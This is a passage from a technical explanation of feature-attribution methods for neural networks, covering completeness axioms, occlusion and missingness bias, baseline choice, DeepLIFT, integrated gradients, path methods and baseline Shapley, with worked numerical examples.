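Srinivas and Fleuret solve it differently, by scoring the model's constants along with its features. On the day with T = 5 and w = 5, the temperature would get −1.5, the wind 0.5 and the constant 6, which add up to the output of 5 without a baseline. For the ReLU function at x = 2, their method assigns the whole output to the leading constant, 1, and nothing to x. This accurately describes the calculation, since the ReLU outputs 0 and only the constant is left. But the scores don't show that setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

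A different change is to make Sensitivity(b) local, so that a feature gets a score of zero wherever the function doesn't depend on it within some distance δ of the input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau use a step function to show that this contradicts completeness, and the ReLU function also shows this. With δ = 0.5, the function is flat within δ of x = 2, so the local axiom requires a score of 0, but completeness with a baseline of 0 requires a score of 1.

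Strengthening the axioms can also fail, by making them contradict each other. Suppose that two features interchangeable in the function must always get equal scores, even when their values differ. For x1 + x2 at (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, completeness then requires the scores (2, 2). But completeness and Sensitivity(b) give the term x1 the scores (3, 0) and the term x2 the scores (0, 1). If we also require linearity, which means that the attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of their attributions, the scores for x1 + x2 have to be (3, 1).

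The original axioms are still consistent, since integrated gradients satisfy all of them. But the local version fails, so no better method can remove the gradient's disagreement with completeness. In a flat region, the correct score is zero if the question is local and the full difference in output if the question is about the baseline.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also argue that the axioms force every method towards gradient × input, and so towards its known faults, such as a tendency to act as an edge detector. They show that any method with completeness, Sensitivity(b) and linearity gives each feature its slope times its displacement, plus a remainder. If the attributions also change by at most L times any change in the model's outputs, the remainder is at most

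L · d · M / 2,

where d is the number of features and M is the function's largest curvature. For a nearly linear model the remainder is small. But for g at (1, 1) both slopes are zero, so the remainder is the entire attribution. With 150,000 features and a sharply curved network, the bound allows almost anything.

The assumption about L also excludes integrated gradients, the most popular complete method, so the theorem has less bearing on that method than it seems to. Adding 0.001·sin(1000·(x1 − x2)) to g changes no output by more than 0.001. But along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), it adds 1 to the slope for x1 and subtracts 1 from the slope for x2, so the two integrated gradients change by 1 and −1. Raising the sine's frequency and lowering its amplitude in proportion keeps these changes the same while the change in outputs shrinks towards zero, so no L is large enough.

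Taimeskhanov and Garreau instead keep only the linearity axiom. They choose attributions for simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and build other models from these. In one version, a feature's score is the model's output averaged over all values of the other features. On g this gives (0.5, 0.5) at (0, 0), where the output is zero, and for a model that always returns 7 it gives every feature a score of 7. These averages may be useful, but they no longer divide a total among the features.

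### Whether the scores should add up

Some sceptics even doubt that anyone needs completeness. They think there is no sensible way to get it, and that trying to achieve it makes the explanation depend on how the model behaves near the baseline, which may be of no interest.

Defenders of completeness reply that it normalises the scores. If nothing fixes their total, the scores can be arbitrarily large or small, and it is hard to see in what sense they attribute the output to the features. This is a good reason to want a fixed total, but it doesn't by itself justify trusting how a complete method divides that total among the features.

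In *Soft Local Completeness*, Haddad, Barkan and colleagues make that point with a map that gives every pixel the same score. Multiplying the map by a suitable factor makes its scores sum to the difference in output, so it satisfies completeness but explains nothing. It even satisfies Sensitivity(a), since a feature that is the only one changed gets a non-zero score. But it violates Sensitivity(b), because a feature that the model ignores gets a non-zero score too. Sundararajan and colleagues never proposed completeness as the only requirement, so the example is an argument against using completeness alone, not against their full set of axioms. Rescaling also can't make every method complete. For example, the occlusion scores for g are (0, 0), and no factor makes them add up to 1.

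A method can also be complete by construction. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves completeness for its attributions, measures how far numerical error moves the sum of the computed scores from the total, and reports the scores without rescaling. Completeness here is a check on the computation, which a rescaled map would always pass, whatever the numerical error.

Haddad and colleagues also deny that completeness is necessary, because several respected methods lack it and still do well in tests. They propose a local form of completeness. When part of an image is blacked out, the scores of the visible pixels must add up to the amount by which the class probability exceeds that of an all-black image. In their illustration, a picture of an owl has a class probability of 0.8 both intact and under each of three different masks. Only a central stripe is visible in all four versions, so scores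 that total 0.8 within the stripe and are zero elsewhere satisfy every requirement.

With redundant features, the requirements contradict each other. For g at (1, 1), each feature alone gives an output of 1, so each should score 1, but the two together also give 1, so their scores should add up to 1. Haddad and colleagues recognise that an exact solution is often impossible, so they adjust the scores to make the squared errors small, dividing each squared error by the number of visible features. Counting each of the three combinations once and leaving out their extra terms for smoothing, the best scores for g are 0.75 each. These add up to 1.5, which is 50% more than the total to be explained. Unlike (0.5, 0.5), these scores reflect that either feature is enough by itself, but they give up the fixed total that the defenders of completeness wanted.

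Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) argue in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness can mislead people. Users may want to know how the model behaves near the input, for example whether a higher credit score would improve a loan applicant's chances, or whether a network reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. They prove that if a method is complete and linear, and the class of possible models is rich enough, no rule for interpreting the method's scores is guaranteed to answer such questions better than random guessing.

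An example with one feature shows why. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1, and the functions x and 3x − 2x². Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But the gradient at the input is 1 for x and −1 for 3x − 2x². Someone who takes the positive score as a reason to increase the feature will therefore be right about the first function and wrong about the second.

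The theorem concerns the worst case, and a user may know enough about the model to rule out such cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also test averages over polynomial models and run experiments on eight datasets. They find failures there too. For questions about larger changes, where the gradient is also unreliable, they recommend running the model repeatedly on the changed inputs. These results don't show that complete attributions are wrong about the difference from the baseline, but people use them to answer local questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

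The value of completeness depends on how the attributions are used. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it when the output matters as a quantity, such as an insurance premium, and not just as a way to pick the top label. In one of their examples, a network predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. They report that pairs of bonded atoms contribute 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. Such percentages are meaningful only if the contributions add up to a known total.

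The sum of the scores doesn't matter if one needs only a ranking. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method that learns which parts of a language model to keep when only a given number can be kept. Its scores matter only relative to each other, so adding the same constant to all of them changes their sum but not the selection. The paper states that the method is neither complete nor linear.

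## Global perturbations: replacing a feature with zero

Occlusion replaces part of the input with a fixed value, usually zero, and records how much the output drops. In the simplest version, which Ancona and colleagues call Occlusion-1, the score of feature i is

f(x) − f(x with feature i set to 0).

On the cold day in the house model (T = 5, w = 5), setting the wind to zero lowers the heat demand from 5 to 4.5 kilowatts, so the wind gets a score of 0.5. Setting the temperature to zero raises the demand to 6.5 kilowatts, so the temperature gets −1.5. Both scores are accurate for the model, but only the first looks like the effect of removing something, because a wind speed of zero means there is no wind, while zero degrees is still a temperature, and a low one.

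### Occlusion on an image

Changing a single pixel rarely affects an image classifier's output much, so people usually cover a whole patch. Zeiler and Fergus did this with a grey square to test whether a network recognises the object in a picture or relies on the surroundings. According to the review *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022), the probability of the correct class fell steadily as they covered more of the object.

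Suppose that a network gives a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels a probability of 0.95 for "cat", and that the patch measures 16 by 16 pixels. The procedure is:

1. Cover the top left corner with the patch, run the network and note the new probability of "cat".
2. Subtract it from 0.95. The difference is the score of that corner.
3. Move the patch 16 pixels along and repeat until it has been everywhere.
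4. Show the scores as a heatmap.

If covering the cat's face lowers the probability to 0.60, the face scores 0.35. A piece of carpet might score 0.01. Covering a dog in the background might raise the probability to 0.98, so the dog scores −0.03, which makes it evidence against "cat".

There are 14 × 14 = 196 positions, so the heatmap is coarse. Moving the patch in smaller steps gives a finer map, but the patches then overlap. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) gives the general formula for the score of a pixel,

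Σ_j (p(x) − p(x_j)) · M_j,

where p is the class probability, x_j is the image with patch j covered, and M_j is 1 if the pixel lies under patch j and 0 otherwise. With steps of 8 pixels there are 729 patches. Most pixels lie under four of them but the corners under only one, so it seems fairer to divide each sum by the number of patches that cover the pixel.

### The case for zero

Occlusion needs a replacement value because a trained model can't run with an input missing. The house model, for example, can't return a prediction without a number for the wind. One could train a second model on temperature alone, but it might use the temperature differently. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image and need a value at every position, so pixels can't be left out, as Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. Ancona and colleagues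 add that the replacement has to be a valid input, so the same number can represent either a missing feature or one that really has that value.

Their argument for zero starts from how a network computes. Each unit multiplies its inputs z_i by weights w_i, adds a constant b called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function φ:

φ(Σ_i w_i·z_i + b).

Suppose that every bias is zero and that the activation function satisfies φ(0) = 0, as ReLU and tanh do. If all inputs are zero, every unit in the first layer returns φ(0) = 0. Each later layer then also receives only zeros, so every class score is zero. The softmax turns these equal scores into equal probabilities, which would be 0.1% each for a network with a thousand classes. This is a reasonable formal sense in which an all-zero input contains no information.

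Real networks usually have biases, and some nonlinearities don't map zero to zero (the sigmoid function returns 0.5). Ancona and colleagues say that the output for a zero input is still often near zero, and they call zero a reasonable, though arbitrary, choice.

The argument is about an input in which everything is zero, and Jain and colleagues object that it doesn't carry over to an image that is only partly black. Zeroing a single feature also has some justification, because it removes the term w_i·x_i from every sum in the first layer, exactly as if the feature's connections to the network had been cut. But the biases, which were learned with the feature connected, stay the same. In the house model, zeroing the temperature leaves the constant of 6 kilowatts, which makes sense only together with the temperature term it offsets.

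### Features that are already zero

If a feature's value is already zero, replacing it with zero changes nothing, so its score is zero however the model uses it. In a photograph of a black camera, with black encoded as 0, the pixels of the camera's body get no credit for the label "camera", and all of it goes to the reflections, the lettering and the background. On a windless day at 0 °C, the house needs 6 kilowatts of heat, but occlusion gives both temperature and wind speed a score of zero. If a loan applicant has missed no payments, the number of missed payments also gets a score of zero, even if the clean record helped the applicant.

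Other replacement values have the same problem with different inputs. For example, covering the uniformly grey side of an elephant with a patch of the same grey doesn't change the image, so it can't show that a network relies on that region. Mucsányi and colleagues call the difficulty of encoding "no information" the main caveat for a whole group of attribution methods.

Whether a zero baseline can give credit to black pixels depends on how the pixels are encoded. Ancona and colleagues scaled the MNIST images of handwritten digits so that the background was −1 and the pen strokes were 1. Zero was therefore a mid-grey, and background pixels could get credit. In one example, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit 0. Those pixels would have scored zero if the background had been encoded as 0.

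### Zero depends on the encoding

A function of one temperature shows how large this effect can be. Let f = 2·T, with T in degrees Celsius, and take a day at 10 °C. The output is 20. One can write the same function for temperatures in kelvin or Fahrenheit, and the output on that day stays at 20, but setting the input to zero now means something else:

| Unit | Formula | Input | Output at an input of 0 | Score |
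| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Celsius | 2·T | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Fahrenheit | 2·(T − 32)/1.8 | 50 | −35.6 | 55.6 |
| Kelvin | 2·(T − 273.15) | 283.15 | −546.3 | 566.3 |

All three scores are correct, but each compares the day with a different temperature: the freezing point of water (0 °C), a very cold winter's day (0 °F) or absolute zero (0 K). The earlier switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit left the temperature's contribution unchanged because the baseline stayed at the same physical temperature, 20 °C. Here the baseline is the number zero, which is a different physical temperature on each scale.

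Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated the problem on a neural network. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Then they made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values lay between −1 and 0. They didn't retrain it. If m is the shift, a first-layer unit computes

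w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b,

so changing the bias from b to b − w·m cancels the shift exactly. The two networks have the same weights and the same output for every digit, and both classify 98.3% of the images correctly.

Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should give both networks the same map, a requirement they call input invariance. The plain gradient met this requirement, but gradient × input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a zero baseline did not. Integrated gradients met it when the baseline was a black image, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the images, so the difference between each image and the baseline stayed the same.

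They didn't test occlusion, but the formula implies that it would give the two networks almost complementary maps, even though the networks agree on every digit. In the first network, zero is the background value, so occlusion erases pen strokes and only stroke pixels can get a nonzero score. In the second, zero is the value of a full-strength stroke, so occlusion leaves those strokes unchanged and draws ink on the background. Only background pixels and the grey edges of strokes can then get a nonzero score.

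Kindermans and colleagues then chose shifts that also defeated the black baseline. After they added a checkerboard to every image, the checkerboard appeared in the maps made with integrated gradients, whichever baseline they used. They even computed a shift that made a chosen picture appear. If s is the desired map and ∇f the gradient, the shift

m = s/∇f − x

turns the input into s/∇f, and multiplying this by the gradient gives s. With a hand-drawn cat as s, and the shift limited to 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible, a cat showed up in the explanation of a digit.

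This is a serious warning for anyone who uses zero, or the lowest pixel value, without checking what it stands for, but it is weaker as an objection to baselines in general. If one adds the shift to the baseline as well as to the images, the outputs, the displacements, and the integrated gradients and occlusion maps stay the same. The black baseline failed on the checkerboard because Kindermans and colleagues defined it as a uniform image of the lowest value, and after the shift a uniform image no longer corresponds to a blank one. One should therefore choose a state of the world as the baseline, such as "no ink" or "0 °C", and use the encoding to work out its numerical value.

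### How much to remove at once

Ancona and colleagues covered the same photograph with grey squares of several sizes and got clearly different maps. Only the larger squares produced maps that concentrated on the main subject.

The review *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) explains why it is difficult to choose a patch size. A patch too small to cover a pattern has little effect, while one that is too large doesn't show where the important part is. The review also warns that occlusion may miss a combination of pixels that no single patch can cover.

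For example, removing either feature alone from the smoke-detector function g at (1, 1) has no effect. If the two features were neighbouring pixels, a patch two pixels wide would cover both, and the output would drop by 1. If they were in opposite corners of the image, no patch smaller than the whole image would cover both. For the same reason, a cat's head and tail can both get low scores when a network recognises the cat equally well by either one.

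The opposite happens when the features affect the output only in combination. For the function x1·x2 at (1, 1), removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the scores sum to 2, although the output is only 1.

Ancona and colleagues rewrite a feature's Occlusion-1 score as its value times the function's average slope as the feature rises from zero to that value, with all other features fixed at their actual values. For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Occlusion-1 therefore detects the feature even though saturation makes the gradient zero at x = 2. For g at (1, 1), the other detector stays at 1 the whole time, so the slope and the score are both zero and Occlusion-1 misses the feature.

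The right patch size depends on the purpose. A doctor who wants to know whether a lesion a few millimetres wide matters needs a smaller patch than one who wants to know whether the whole lung does.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Ordinary classifiers are not trained on photographs with black squares cut into them, so the output may drop because of the square itself rather than what it hides. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

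Jain and colleagues measured it on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 classes, by removing patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they turned the patches black. ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. For this model, they left out the tokens of the removed patches, which was possible because its later layers accept any number of tokens.

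With half the image blacked out, the ResNet often predicted one of a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It labeled a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black, so it was apparently classifying the pattern of squares. Even with a quarter of the image blacked out, most of its changed predictions were unrelated to the picture. The transformer kept its original prediction until much more of the image was removed, and its mistakes were sensible, for example a sea slug instead of a flatworm.

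The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least important patches first. They judged importance by the ResNet's saliency map, whose reliability is doubtful for the reasons given earlier. But the ResNet's frequent crossword predictions don't depend on the order of removal, and they are hard to explain as a loss of information.

The comparison changes both the network and the way of removing patches, so Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for the transformer. The transformer then showed less bias than the ResNet but more than when they dropped the tokens, so both differences contribute. The bias also appeared in several other convolutional networks and with other patch sizes, though very large patches reduced it. Replacing black with the average colour or random colours made little difference. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but a fully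 blurred image is still roughly recognisable, so blurring doesn't fully remove the content.

To see how this affects explanations, Jain and colleagues used LIME, which switches off random sets of patches, runs the model on each version, and fits a linear model that predicts the class score from the patches that are left. The linear model's weights are the patches' scores. They ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the highest-scoring patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the rankings from two colours agreed hardly more than two random rankings would. With dropped tokens, the transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because the calculation doesn't involve a fill colour, so the agreement isn't evidence that the explanations are right.

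#### Text

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, studied the same problem in language models. They trained BERT and RoBERTa ten times each on two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Then they removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens (words or parts of words) at random. They removed the same tokens in five ways, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method of removal.

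Setting a token's numbers to zero was a poor choice. With BERT on film reviews, it lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than replacing the token with MASK, a placeholder from BERT's original training. Making the model's attention skip the token also worked well. Cutting tokens out of the sentence was up to 4.72 points worse than skipping them. Averaging over plausible replacement words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

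Hase and colleagues also dispute the usual complaint about such inputs, that one can't tell whether the output dropped because information was lost or because the input was strange. They argue that for a given trained model the cause is clear: the prediction changed because the features were replaced. They object to these inputs for a different reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on chance factors such as its random initial weights.

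Their example is a model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Removing the only word leaves just a MASK token, which never occurs in the training data for this task. Suppose that models from two training runs both give "good" a probability of 0.9 for positive, but give MASK 0.5 and 0.8. The word then scores 0.4 in one run and 0.1 in the other, although both models learned the same thing about it. For images, the objection seems to me only partly right, because the response to black squares is at least systematic. But a user who asks why a model classified an image as a flatworm still doesn't want to learn that the model tends to see crosswords in black squares.

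#### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to include damaged inputs in training. Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet on images with half the patches blacked out, and its predictions became much more stable. Retraining changed little for the transformer with dropped tokens, which suggests that it already handled missing tokens well. Hase and colleagues added to every training batch a copy of each text with at least half of its tokens removed. This improved accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points, almost eliminated the differences between removal methods, and lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points. However, the explanation then describes the retrained model, which is fine for someone about to deploy that model but of little use for finding out why an existing model made a particular decision.

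Another approach is to correct the scores without changing the model. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* adjusts each drop in probability by how typical the covered image is, so that strange images count for less. But a region may then score low because covering it produces a strange image, even if the network relies on that region.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found missingness bias in medical models. One vision transformer correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but its prediction flipped to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. Transformers can evidently show this bias too when researchers black out patches instead of dropping the tokens.

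Their remedy corrects only the model's final outputs. If z is the list of class scores for a damaged input, they replace it with

W·z + b,

and choose the matrix W and the list b so that the corrected predictions match, as far as possible, the model's predictions for the intact inputs. With two classes this takes only six numbers, and there is a single best value of the fitting objective, which standard methods can find. On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, the correction often reduced the bias more than retraining did, though retraining was better on the brain scans. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often superficial, a tilt in the outputs rather than damage to what the network computes inside.

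They measure bias by how far the frequencies of the predicted classes shift when features are missing. This measure can also count sensible behaviour as bias. If nearly the whole scan is black, the best guess for every patient is the more common diagnosis, so the frequencies shift sharply. Sridhar and colleagues partly answer this by reporting that predictions still shift towards "healthy" when they don't black out the central patches, where the tumour is most likely to be.

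Some models, such as XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, accept missing values directly, so in principle they don't need a replacement value. But using this option made the bias worse on two of the three tabular datasets. Accepting missing values doesn't help much if the model never learned how to handle them.

### Running time

For the 196 patches above, occlusion takes only 197 runs of the model. Testing all pairs of patches to find redundancy takes another 19,110 runs. Testing every possible set is infeasible, since there are 2^196 of them, or about 10^59. Replacing each patch with many alternatives instead of a single value multiplies the number of runs again, and Ancona and colleagues report that one such method can take hours for a single image.

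Methods usually test only a sample of the sets. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 random combinations of patches per image. RISE covers the image with many random masks and averages them, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) criticizes such methods for usually producing only one score per region. These scores can't show that either of two regions is enough, even if the runs revealed it.

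### A measured change in the output

*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* describes these methods as input-output experiments that are closer to faithful attribution than pure gradients, because they measure how the model behaves when evidence is removed or kept. Occlusion changes the input and measures the resulting output instead of predicting it from the gradient.

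Occlusion also works on models whose gradients are uninformative. A decision tree that returns 5 kilowatts below 10 degrees and 1 kilowatt above has a slope of zero everywhere except at 10 degrees, but changing the temperature from 5 to 20 degrees lowers its output by 4 kilowatts. Occlusion only requires running the model, so it can be used without access to the weights, for example on a model behind a web service.

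The result is a fact about the model even when the input is strange. The tumour classifier returns "healthy" when certain irrelevant patches are black, and a hospital whose scanner sometimes produces black strips would want to know this. But it would be a mistake to conclude that those patches were evidence of a tumour. A careful report of an occlusion result therefore states the whole intervention, for example that covering these 256 pixels with mid-grey lowered the probability of "cat" from 0.95 to 0.60. Anyone with access to the model can check that claim by running it twice.

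## Hybrid methods: adding up gradients from the baseline to the input

Occlusion directly measures the effect of a large change, but it needs a run of the model for every patch. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one pass, though these only describe the effects of tiny changes. Hybrid methods use slopes to estimate the effect of changing the input all the way to a baseline. They differ in where they measure the slopes and how they combine them.

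### Gradient × input

The simplest hybrid multiplies each slope at the input by the feature's displacement:

score of feature i = (slope of f for feature i at x) · (x_i − x′_i).

With a baseline of zero, this is gradient × input. The scores add up to how much the output would change if the slopes at x stayed the same all the way to the baseline.

Ancona and colleagues class this method as global, while *GANMEX* classes it as local. The label matters only if the slopes change between the baseline and the input.

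In a ReLU network without biases, the slopes are constant along the straight line from zero to the input, even though the network isn't linear. Multiplying every feature by a positive number multiplies the input of every unit by the same number, so the same units stay on and the class score is multiplied by that number too. Gradient × input therefore adds up exactly to the class score. For example, the network x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) returns the smaller of its two features. At (1, 3) it returns 1 and its slopes are (1, 0), so gradient × input gives (1, 0). Real networks have biases, which can switch units on or off along the line, as in the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the earlier sections.

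### DeepLIFT: finite differences in place of slopes

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, keeps the backward pass but changes the slopes. Ancona and colleagues show that its basic version works as follows. Run the network on both the input and the baseline, and record the values z and z′ that enter each nonlinear unit φ. In the backward pass, replace the unit's slope with

(φ(z) − φ(z′)) / (z − z′),

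and multiply the result for each feature by its displacement. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2. The score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the whole change in output. Gradient × input gives zero here.

The price is that the scores can depend on how somebody wrote the network down. Sundararajan and colleagues require implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions. They test this on two networks:

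A = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

A subtracts the 1 after the first layer and B subtracts it before, but their outputs are the same for every input. Both return 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). In A, the outer unit's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1/2, so DeepLIFT gives x1 a score of 1.5 and x2 a score of −0.5. In B, the outer unit's ratio is 1. The unit that receives x1 − 1 has a ratio of 2/3, because its input rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2. DeepLIFT therefore gives x1 a score of 2 and x2 a score of −1.

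Ordinary slopes avoid this problem because of the chain rule: however one splits a function into steps, the slopes of the steps combine into the slope of the whole. Finite differences don't combine in this way once a unit adds up several features. (The formula that Sundararajan and colleagues print to illustrate the failure is actually an identity, because its middle terms cancel. The failure needs at least two features.)

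They point out that two training runs could produce different weights for the same function, and that attributions shouldn't differ for that reason. An engineer who wants to know how one particular network computes its output might accept the difference. But comparing an input with a baseline concerns only the outputs, and the gap between 1.5 and 2 doesn't correspond to any difference in the model's behaviour.

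Sundararajan and colleagues make the same objection to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), but whether it holds in this example depends on the variant. In the version that Ancona and colleagues analyse, a unit's bias can absorb part of the relevance. On a ReLU network this version is identical to gradient × input, and it gives (3, −1) for both A and B. If the biases absorb nothing, the scores are (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B, as with DeepLIFT.

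DeepLIFT also fails when a network multiplies features. Ancona and colleagues mention the function ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2), which is 1 at (2, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). DeepLIFT replaces the slopes of the two ReLUs with the ratios 1/2 and 1, but keeps the product's slopes at the input, which are both 1. The scores are 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1 for x1 and 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 for x2, so they add up to twice the actual change. The smoke-detector function g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − x1·x2 has no ReLU slopes for this version of DeepLIFT to replace, so the method reduces to gradient × input and gives (0, 0) at (1, 1).

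Products of this kind are common. LSTMs, an older type of language network, use them to open and close gates. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT gave meaningless results for such networks. In their other tests, its scores correlated closely with those of integrated gradients, so they recommend it as a fast approximation in those cases.

### Deriving integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) keeps the ordinary slopes but measures them at many points. Start at the baseline and move in a straight line to the input. After a fraction α of the way, the current point is x′ + α·(x − x′). Moving on by a tiny fraction dα changes feature i by (x_i − x′_i)·dα, and the output therefore changes by

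Σ_i (slope for feature i at the current point) · (x_i − x′_i) · dα.

Each term in this sum belongs to one feature. Keep a separate account for each feature and add up its terms over the whole journey:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ (slope for feature i at x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

The integral is the feature's average slope along the line. Together, the attributions include every change in the output along the line, so they add up to f(x) − f(x′) and the method satisfies completeness. The method is also implementation-invariant because it uses only the function's slopes. For A and B at (3, 1), the output stays at 0 for the first half of the line and then rises, with a slope of 1 for the first feature and −1 for the second, so both networks get (1.5, −0.5).

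For g, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the line passes through the points (α, α), where both slopes are 1 − α. Their average is 1/2, so each detector gets a score of 1/2. Gradient × input gave (0, 0) because it uses only the slopes at the end of the line, where both are zero.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σ_k (slope for feature i at x′ + (k/m)·(x − x′)), with k = 1, …, m.

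For g, this formula gives each feature a score of (m − 1)/(2m). With 20 steps, each score is 0.475 and their sum is 5% below the total. With 300 steps, the shortfall is 0.3%. The sum is too low because the formula measures each slope at the end of its step, where the slopes of g are below their average for that step. Measuring in the middle of each step gives exactly 1/2 for any number of steps, because the slopes of g fall at a constant rate.

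Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the scores add up to the difference in output, and using more steps if they don't.

Some of their applications are more informative than a plausible heatmap. In a chemistry network, several atoms of the same molecule got identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine the atoms with the features of their bonds, so atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond had to contribute equally. In a network that classifies questions by the type of answer needed, the scores showed that the word "charles" counted towards a yes/no answer. The chemistry finding is stronger evidence because inspecting the architecture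 confirmed it independently of the scores.

### The path as a second choice

Nothing in this bookkeeping requires a straight line. Along any path from the baseline to the input, one can add up each feature's slope times its small movements, and the total is still f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call all such attributions path methods. On g, the path decides who gets the credit:

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | x1 | x2 |
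| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 first, then x2 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 0 | 1 |
| Along the curve x2 = x1² | 2/3 | 1/3 |

If x1 moves first, it sets off the alarm alone, and x2 then changes nothing. In general, the slope of g with respect to x1 is 1 − x2, so x1's score is the area above the path when x1 is horizontal and x2 is vertical. A path that only goes up and to the right can give x1 any score between 0 and 1. If the path may also turn back, the scores have no bounds, because each anticlockwise lap around the edge of the square adds 1 to x1's score and subtracts 1 from x2's. Two such laps followed by the "x1 first" route give (3, −2), the earlier example of absurd scores that completeness allows.

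### Baseline Shapley

Baseline Shapley switches the features from baseline to input value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the resulting scores instead of choosing one path. For g, the two orders give scores (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their average, (0.5, 0.5), agrees with IG.

The two methods disagree about min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers. Suppose a stall has x1 = 1 bun and x2 = 3 sausages. Each hot dog takes one of each, so the stall can make one hot dog. The baseline is a stall with no buns or sausages.

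Along the straight line there are always three times as many sausages as buns. Only an extra fraction of a bun makes more hot dog, so IG gives (1, 0). For baseline Shapley, whichever ingredient is added second completes the hot dog and gets the credit. Each is second in one of the two orders, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2).

The numbers come from Sundararajan and colleagues, who find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. IG's answer identifies the bottleneck, while Shapley's reflects the need for both ingredients. IG's answer can also change abruptly. With 101 sausages, it gives all the credit to the buns if there are 100 buns, and all the credit to the sausages if there are 102. Baseline Shapley divides the credit equally in both cases.

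IG takes less computation than Baseline Shapley for large inputs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and 10,000! orders. Baseline Shapley can sample a few orders, but each takes 10,000 runs of the model, whereas IG takes a few hundred gradient computations. Baseline Shapley also runs the model on patchworks with some pixels from the image and the rest from the baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such unfamiliar inputs could distort the scores. With a black baseline, IG uses darker copies of the whole image, which are probably more familiar to the model.

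The comparison reverses for features that can only be 0 or 1, such as whether a word occurs in a text. The models x1·x2 and x1·x2² return the same output for every input that can occur, and baseline Shapley gives both (1/2, 1/2) at (1, 1). IG gives (1/2, 1/2) for the first but (1/3, 2/3) for the second, because it uses the slopes at fractional values. Implementation invariance doesn't rule out this difference, because the axiom covers only functions that agree on all inputs, including those that never occur.

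### Whether the axioms single out IG

In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues made two uniqueness claims, both too strong as stated. The first, which they took from Friedman's work on cost sharing, is that path methods are the only ones that always satisfy implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. The second is that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. A method preserves symmetry if it gives equal scores to two features that are interchangeable in the function whenever their input values are equal and their baseline values are equal.

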